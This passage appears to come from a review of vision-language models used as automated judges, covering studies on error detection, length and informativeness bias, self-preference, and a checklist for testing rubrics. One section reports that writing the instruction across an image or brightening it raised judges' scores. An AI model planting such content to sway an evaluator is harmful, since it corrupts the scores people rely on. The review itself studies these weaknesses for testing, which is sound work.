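The models often changed their scores after harmless changes too, which casts doubt on all of these results. In plain scoring, Gemini changed its score after 67.7% of the errors and 56.6% of the harmless changes. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to do better than Gemini at scoring named aspects because its scores changed after 75.4% of the errors, but they also changed after 73.7% of the harmless changes. A changed score is therefore almost no evidence that it detected the error. The measure also counts any change in score after an error as a success, even if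 the score rose.

Chance could explain part of the benefit of naming aspects. If an evaluator scores three relevant aspects and each score has a 20% chance of changing at random, at least one will change 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). FOCUS would count that change as catching the error.

Pairwise comparison does even worse on harmless changes. If Khan and colleagues used the same measure for both kinds of change, Gemini's plain comparison picked the original in 86.9% of pairs with an error and 85.4% of pairs with a harmless change. Asking which response is better encourages the evaluator to find a difference, and even a trivial one can decide the verdict when the right answer is a tie. When each response is scored on its own, a trivial difference can leave the score unchanged, but so can a small error. Some of the "harmless" changes may also have made the response slightly worse.

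Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison with named aspects as the most reliable method. It was the most sensitive method they tested, but their results don't show that it is best at telling errors from harmless changes.

### What a general rubric can't show

In FOCUS, adding a rubric to plain scoring made Gemini miss slightly more errors. That result doesn't apply directly to user-written rubrics, because FOCUS uses the same general standard for every response, covering qualities such as relevance, clarity and completeness. Misidentifying the topping on one cupcake in a photograph hardly affects any of those. A rubric for that photograph could include the criterion "identifies the sprinkles on the pink cupcakes", which would direct the evaluator to that detail.

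A user's rubric can also make an error irrelevant. If the only criterion is a friendly tone, an error about the sprinkles shouldn't lower the score. About a tenth of the errors in FOCUS make a response vaguer or less complete but not false, for example by replacing "a Tesla" with "a vehicle". An evaluator could reasonably ignore those too if the rubric is about factual accuracy.

### Feedback that names an error the score ignores

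Khan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini's feedback mentioned errors that its scores didn't reflect. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the feedback identified any mistake. It sometimes did, more often in single-answer scoring than in comparison, but counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so most of the missed errors were missing from the feedback too. This check may overcount detections, because it accepted any mistake, including one they hadn't planted.

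This mismatch isn't always a fault. The rubric for the telephone photograph allows small slips at a score of 4, so a response with one slip and one with two could both deserve a 4. But if a response gets a score of 5 and feedback that it misidentifies the telephone, either the score or the feedback must be wrong. Users can look for these cases by having the evaluator list its criticisms separately, then reviewing every response with a serious criticism and a high score.

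More reasoning didn't reliably help. Khan and colleagues reran one scoring method and one comparison method at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On written responses, more reasoning reduced the misses in scoring but generally increased them in comparison. The researchers couldn't tell why because they had no access to the models' reasoning.

### Longer and more informative answers

Lee and colleagues balanced the lengths of their training responses, then checked Prometheus-Vision for length bias by plotting the lengths of GPT-4V's responses at each score. They found that longer responses didn't generally get higher scores, and concluded that there was no length bias. The plot can't rule out length bias, because it doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer responses also had more mistakes, an evaluator could reward the length and penalize the mistakes, and the two effects would cancel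 out.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that length is only part of the problem. In one of their examples, the question asks for a park's name, which isn't visible in the photograph. One answer says so, while the other invents a name and claims that it appears on a bench. The evaluator preferred the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name couldn't be determined.

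To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering the answers' accuracy. They compared each evaluator's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on the remaining pairs. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the difference was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After they equalized the lengths of the answers, the differences were still 44.6 and 33.7 points.

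People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs, and GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5%. Together these figures imply that GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time when the more informative answer was better, and 26% of the time when it was worse. (GPT-4o's own result may be inflated, because it also decided which answers were informative.)

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench. Two open models did slightly better without the image on MLLM-as-a-Judge. An evaluator can therefore get most of its score on these benchmarks from the text, though this doesn't prove that evaluators never use the image.

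Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the evaluator first correct both answers against the image, then compare the originals with the corrected version. Accuracy rose by up to 9.8%. Users can try this without any training, but it adds a step and depends on the corrections being right.

### Testing each judging ability separately

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, March 2026) presents M-JudgeBench, a test of 3,712 response pairs grouped by the ability they require instead of by subject. Of its ten groups, four compare right and wrong answers with reasoning of similar length, three test length bias, and three contain responses that reach the right answer but have a mistake in the reasoning.

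The table shows accuracy on four of these groups and overall. In the first three groups, only one response has the right final answer.

| Evaluator | Short reasoning is right, long is wrong | Long reasoning is right, short is wrong | Bare answer is right, long reasoning is wrong | Visual mistake in the reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 23.3% | 99.2% | 64.8% |
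| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 4.4% | 93.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 3.5% | 89.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 2.7% | 90.3% | 50.8% |
| UnifiedReward | 52.6% | 49.9% | 5.2% | 83.5% | 48.0% |
| R1-Reward | 44.9% | 62.8% | 5.9% | 79.8% | 44.5% |

Length bias can favor long or short reasoning. GPT-4.1 strongly favored long reasoning, while Qwen3-VL-4B favored short. UnifiedReward was close to guessing in both of the first two columns, which is the only reason it looks balanced there.

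The most dramatic results are in the third column, where every evaluator scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The right response was little more than "Final Answer: X", while the wrong one had a full explanation. But Chen, Yao and colleagues used only questions that all their response models had failed to answer. The evaluators probably couldn't solve many of them either, and some may have made the same mistake as the wrong response. The results therefore reflect both a bias toward explanations and an inability to find the answer. They still matter to users who expect short answers, since an evaluator may score a confident but wrong paragraph above a correct one-line response.

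UnifiedReward and R1-Reward scored higher overall than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (39.6%), the model they were trained from. But Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher than both without any evaluator training, so choosing a newer starting model may help more than choosing a specialized evaluator.

Training data can also reduce the length problem. Chen, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 142,000 existing pairs, but its average score on the three length groups rose only from 24.7% to 26.2%. Adding 13,000 pairs that combined short and long reasoning with right and wrong answers raised the average to 34.2%. A version that used these pairs in reinforcement learning reached 44.5%, which is still below random guessing.

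### Preference for related models

An evaluator may favor its own responses or its teacher's. Prometheus-Vision gave GPT-4V, its teacher, the highest average score of the five models it graded. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was bias or whether GPT-4V gave better answers. They also found that on LLaVA-Bench, Prometheus-Vision scored other models above LLaVA-1.5, its starting model. That doesn't rule out favoritism, because the other models may have deserved an even larger lead.

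To separate the two, researchers need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this for text by comparing an evaluator's scores for its own responses with reference judgments of the same responses. A similar test for preference toward a teacher would be

excess = (E_T − P_T) − (E_O − P_O)

E_T and P_T are the evaluator's and people's average scores for the teacher's responses, and E_O and P_O are their averages for other models' responses. For example, the evaluator might average 4.6 for the teacher and 3.5 for the others, while people average 4.2 and 3.4. The evaluator then scores the teacher 0.4 points higher than people do and the others 0.1 points higher, so the excess is 0.3. The 45-item study had human scores for responses from GPT-4V and two other models, so Lee and colleagues could have made this comparison, though with a wide margin of error.

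Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference on a much larger scale in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve VLMs each wrote captions for 4,500 images, and each then scored all 54,000 captions, once with reference captions and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores. Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each evaluator. They standardized the columns to remove differences in how generous the evaluators were, then standardized the rows to remove differences in how good the captions were, as judged by the whole group.

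All 12 models rated their own captions higher than this adjustment would predict. The largest value was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the highest possible value among 12, about 3.3. These values measure how far a model's rating of its own captions stands out from the other evaluators' ratings, not how many points the bias adds to a score. If all 12 models share a bias, the method counts it as caption quality.

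LLaVA-1.5 also favored captions from other models in the LLaVA family. Prometheus-Vision could have inherited this bias, but nobody has tested whether it did. Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining scores from several evaluators, which works best if the evaluators come from different families.

### Changes to the image

The image can also mislead an evaluator. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered generated images without changing their main content, for example by brightening them, adding a border or writing the instruction across them. These changes often raised the scores. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, and telling the evaluator to ignore superficial changes helped only a little.

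The effect may be different for written responses than for generated images, because all the responses to a question about a photograph share the same photograph. A bright image might raise all their scores without changing their order. The risk is greater when users compare average scores across different sets of images, especially if some of the images contain text that the evaluator could mistake for an instruction.

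### Charts and other text-rich images

Prometheus-Vision is weak on charts and diagrams. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models as evaluators of chart captions and answers about charts, but left out Prometheus-Vision because it needs its own prompt format. There is therefore no direct comparison to show whether newer models do better.

LLaVA-Critic-7B did best. It chose the same response as GPT-4o in 75.1% of comparisons on questions about charts, 82.8% on captions about a chart's structure and 69.0% on captions about its trends. It was trained on GPT-4o's outputs, which probably raised its agreement with GPT-4o. But LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B, a general model with no evaluator training, was close behind at 72.0%, 78.4% and 66.7%. Newer base models seem to have made open evaluators more usable on charts.

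The evidence that GPT-4o's scores agree with people's is weaker. Two of the study's authors graded 100 sampled responses, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 0.93 points, nearly a whole level on the 1-to-5 rubric.

LLaVA-Critic-7B also had the highest length bias in the study, with a score of 76.4 compared with 21.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Another test used 400 charts, each with two responses that had similar content, but only one followed the instruction's requirements for format, length and structure. Qwen2-VL-7B picked the right response 87.0% of the time, and LLaVA-Critic-7B only 45.5%. The general model, Qwen2-VL-7B, would be the better choice for rubrics that include requirements like these.

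Training a model specifically on charts can increase its bias and make it less accurate on other kinds of diagram. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments about charts. The model's pairwise accuracy on chart questions rose from 54.0% to 61.7%, but its combined length and position bias rose from 63.5 to 79.5, and its accuracy on captions for images of molecules fell from 80.3% to 49.5%.

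### Checks to run on a new rubric

Published results rarely come from images, responses and rubrics like a user's own. A user can learn more by taking about 30 typical responses, choosing some good ones to alter, and running the following checks with the exact prompt they plan to use.

1. **Count unusable outputs.** When Laskar and colleagues asked for verdicts on two criteria in one prompt, LLaVA-Critic-7B's accuracy fell from 76.8% to zero because it never used the required format.
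2. **Grade everything twice.** The differences between the two runs show how much scores change by chance. For comparisons, the second run should reverse the order of the responses, even if the evaluator's training rewarded consistency.
3. **Add one error that matters under the rubric, and separately make a harmless change.** If scores fall by 0.9 points on average after the errors and 0.6 after the harmless changes, only 0.3 of the drop reflects the errors.
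4. **Add an error that the rubric doesn't cover.** The score should stay about the same. If it falls as far as it did in the previous check, the evaluator is probably grading general quality.
5. **Change the length without changing the content.** Add some harmless padding to one copy and remove repetition from another. Unless the rubric mentions brevity or detail, the scores should be similar.
6. **Remove the image, then try an image from another question.** Under a rubric about visual accuracy, the scores should change.
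7. **Have two people grade the original responses under the same rubric.** If they often disagree with each other, the rubric needs clearer levels before anyone blames the evaluator. If they agree, their scores also show whether it is too generous to its own model family or its teacher.

Testing an evaluator on 30 responses can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a moderate one. An evaluator that catches all 30 planted errors could still miss up to about 10% of similar errors, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 3%, it would have to catch all of about 100 planted errors.
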